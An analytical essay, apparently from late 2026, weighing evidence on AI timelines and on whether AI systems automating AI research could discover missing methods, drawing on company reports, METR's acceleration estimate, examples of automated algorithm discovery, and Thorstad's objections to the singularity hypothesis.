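In 2012, the argument that some unknown method would soon produce human-level machines had little support beyond the existence of brains. The network that won that year's ImageNet contest had an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for its nearest rival, but nobody could tell from this how far machines were from doing most human jobs. The opposite argument was no better. Someone who expected fifty years of little progress because nobody knew how to build such machines would have missed both the transformer and reasoning training, neither of which was on any list of expected methods in 2012.

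By late 2026 the evidence about timing is much better for some kinds of work. The benchmarks have become harder, and forecasters have more than one rate to extrapolate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses surveys of Anthropic's employees, who estimated that AI had raised their coding speed from 1.25 times normal to 4 times in seven months. The extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. The forecasters corrected this to about three and a half months because the newest model was unusually far above Anthropic's trend, and one of them prefers five months. Employees may overestimate the benefit, though that would distort the growth rate only if their bias were increasing. Even if the figures are right, they measure only coding speed. Faster coding lets researchers try more ideas, but nobody has measured how many more good ones they find.

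There is less evidence about manual work and work that lasts months than about software and mathematics. Scores on the professional tasks in GDPx are still low, and no established measure tracks how far machines are from learning a job the way a new employee does. The list of what is missing is better than it was in 2012, but nobody can show that it's complete. For these abilities, claiming that someone may find a method soon, or that nobody knows how, is still close to arguing from ignorance. Forecasters no longer need either claim for software and mathematics.

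Both camps could say more clearly what would prove them wrong. Someone who thinks current methods are enough could predict that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling until it reaches several months, and agree that a long plateau despite growing computation would count against their view. Someone who thinks a new idea is necessary could name work that no system built with current methods will do by a given year.

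In 2022, Gary Marcus listed five things he didn't expect AI to manage by 2029, and said he would concede if it managed three. One was to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review that scores old forecasts, thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably already do it, though nobody there reported a proper test. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which looks like the safest of his five predictions.

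## Whether machines could find the missing methods themselves

A forecaster who thinks the current recipe lacks something can still expect it to lead to machines that surpass people. Today's systems wouldn't have to learn a job over six months or cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. They would only have to become good enough at AI research to invent the method that makes those things possible. The argument has three premises:

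1. AI systems can do the research that produces better AI.
2. The speed of that research depends mainly on labour, which AI can supply, and not on experiments or computation.
3. The kind of search these systems do well can reach the missing method.

If all three hold, the missing method should arrive sooner than people would have found it on their own.

The mathematician I. J. Good made a related argument in the 1960s. He reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one. The argument here assumes less, because it starts from a machine that is good at one profession.

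### What the companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

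Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to no human involvement (AL5). At AL4, or "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, or above. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would also have to identify the problem and decide what work to do.

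Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The figures also measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the field advances. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect what happens in real research. It proposes, among other measures, tracking how a company divides its research spending between capital, such as computers, and staff. If machines were replacing researchers, the capital share should rise.

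Two experiments suggest which parts of research AI does well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the first, in which Anthropic's agents ran an open-ended project on AI safety. The project's numerical goal was to close a gap in performance. The agents closed 97% of it, compared with 23% for two human researchers.

The second, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and stronger models have since replaced both of those tested. Still, the agents did very well when success depended on a score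 but failed when it depended on experts' judgement.

### An outside measurement of the speed-up

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the point at which AI's help doubles the pace of AI progress. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model in September, found no sustained doubling due to AI. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor.)

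By November the company's position had changed. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that the model doesn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model, while the filing relies on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

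The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing researchers and examining results from unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR accepted free use of Claude but no payment.

METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

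METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, slightly short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

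Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two weaknesses in the estimate that METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times.

Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

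Staff surveys give much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

The first premise is therefore true in a limited sense. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic a good deal, but mostly as an assistant. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

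### Labour, experiments and computation

Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a researcher spends half their time coding and AI makes coding 12 times as fast, the whole job becomes about 1.85 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the whole job would be only twice as fast. Employees could therefore be right that AI makes some of their work 12 times as fast even if the company's progress has only doubled. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled how faster coding affects research when other work limits progress, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

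At Anthropic, one of those limits is human attention. The Next Web reports that checking code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions, feedback or approval. Setting up and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. More agents won't remove this limit unless people trust them to make more decisions.

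Computing power is a harder limit to overcome, because researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. OpenAI provided some indirect evidence in August, when it restricted work on Astra for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in one group of training workloads fell by 59%. Researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models. They evidently had more experiments to run than their computing power allowed.

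Economists describe the question as whether labour can substitute for computation. If it can, a company with ten times as many researchers could get much more out of the same chips by designing smaller experiments and discarding bad ideas earlier. If it can't, the extra researchers would mostly be waiting to use the chips. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from about a decade of data on leading AI companies. Labour and computation looked like good substitutes in one version of their analysis, but not substitutable at all in a second version, in which experiments had to grow along with the largest models.

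METR's findings offer some support for the second premise, since progress sped up without faster growth in training computation. METR also saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR changed its view of these bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in the conclusion. The Decoder reports that even in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, the supply of computation limits the pace.

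### Improving a known method and inventing a new one

Most documented successes are improvements to existing methods. Besides its result on multiplying matrices, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a calculation used in training Gemini. Google reported that this made the calculation 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The saving was valuable, but it didn't change the kind of model being trained.

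Automated searches have also found new learning rules. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google began with empty programs and let simulated evolution fill them with basic mathematical operations. The search produced a two-layer neural network that trained itself by backpropagation, though the researchers had built in neither idea. Both ideas were decades old, and rediscovering them was difficult because even for a trivial task, a good program could be as rare as one in a trillion.

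A second Google team, led by Xiangning Chen, found something new in 2023. Instead of taking larger steps where the loss is steeper, the new rule, called Lion, looks only at the direction of a running average of the slopes, and moves every weight by the same amount:

w ← w − η sign(c)

Here c is the running average, and sign(c) is +1 or −1. The full rule also shrinks the weights slightly. Lion needs less memory than the usual method and worked as well or better on many tasks. But researchers had already used both running averages and signs, so the search had found a new combination of known parts. People also had to simplify the cluttered program the search produced.

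Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, from 2025, comes closer to an invention. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues used a network to discover a rule for reinforcement learning, drawing on the experience of many agents in many environments. Human-designed rules usually have an agent predict something specific, such as its future reward, but DiscoRL's agents learned to make predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. The rule beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games and did well in environments that weren't used to discover it.

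No one knew DiscoRL's rule until the search found it, which refutes the claim that machines can only refine what people give them. But people chose the framework, the environments and the measure of success. None of these discoveries is close in importance to the transformer, though a company might keep a more important one secret.

The searches all relied on a score that could be computed quickly and with little computation, as the mathematics results of 2026 relied on a proof checker. There may be no such score for a new foundation for AI, because a design whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's does, can look worse than the old one in small tests. Suppose the old design needs C operations to reach a given level of performance and the new one needs 50 × C^0.9. When C is 10¹⁵, the new design needs about 58% more computation than the old one, so a search that tests ideas at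 that scale will reject it. When C is 10²⁰, the new design needs only half as much. Finding it would require much larger tests or a theoretical reason to expect its advantage to grow.

Abilities that take a long time to show raise a similar problem. A method for learning on the job over six months may look no better than taking notes until an agent has used it for weeks. Agents can test many such methods at once if they have enough computers, but they can't always shorten each test.

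### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that self-improving machines are unlikely to quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that their progress will then keep accelerating.

Thorstad's first main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Chips kept improving at the rate of Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put far more money and labour into research, which became 18 times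 less productive over that period. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem rather than from who is working on it.

He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits, such as the time it takes to build chip factories and power stations. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

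Finally, he warns against extrapolating from fast growth. A 1960 model fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date passed this month, with a little over eight billion people alive.

Supporters of self-improvement can answer some of these objections. The chess result depends on the scale used. Under the usual rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. A trend can also survive a steep fall in research productivity if the amount of research grows fast enough, as happened with chips, and AI could supply much more research.

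Suppose each round of improvement doubles the speed of research, and the first round takes 12 months. If each round is 1.5 times as hard as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. If each is three times as hard, they take 18 and 27 months. Progress speeds up if difficulty less than doubles each round and slows down if it more than doubles, even though the systems improve in both cases.

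Nobody has measured that number well enough to settle the matter. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as showing no strong diminishing returns so far, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. One year of faster progress also doesn't show how hard the next several rounds will be. Thorstad makes a similar point against David Chalmers, who used Turing's invention of the computer to argue that small gains in ability lead to large gains in what people design. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the beginning of the field, when the easy ideas were still there to find. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast automated AI research, and that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

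Thorstad's strongest points apply more to Good's argument than to the search for a missing method. He disputes the idea of progress through many orders of magnitude, but accepts that declining productivity may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Finding one or two more ideas may be such a step, if that is all AI needs to surpass people at most professions, but his objection applies in full if it needs ten, each harder than the last.

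### What automated research does to a forecast

A forecast that relies on automated research still relies on an unknown method, but the rate of discovery no longer depends on humans alone. If one insight is missing and insights are found at a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of finding it within three years is 45%. Doubling the rate raises that to 70%. But METR measured a doubling in benchmark scores, not in insights. If AI mostly speeds up the refinement of known methods, the chance could stay close to 45%.

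The same uncertainty affects forecasts like Davidson's that count research effort. OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human one, so counting them equally with people would roughly quadruple the company's measured research effort. Counting only work that might lead to a new idea could leave the total almost unchanged.

Automated research also means that machine learning could lead to machines that surpass humans even if those machines need other methods too. For example, a successor to today's language models might discover that hand-written rules are essential and build a system around them that surpasses people.

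Current systems' weaknesses also matter less to the date, because a research system doesn't need to be able to fix a boiler to invent a better way of training robots. However, research itself may require some of the missing abilities. Good researchers learn from months of failed experiments and develop a sense of which problems are worth pursuing, and learning over months is one of the main things current systems are said to lack. If a system can't discover how to learn this way without already having the ability, people will have to make the discovery or supply the judgement while machines do the rest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is a researcher that works under human supervision, so the company could meet it while people still chose which ideas to pursue.
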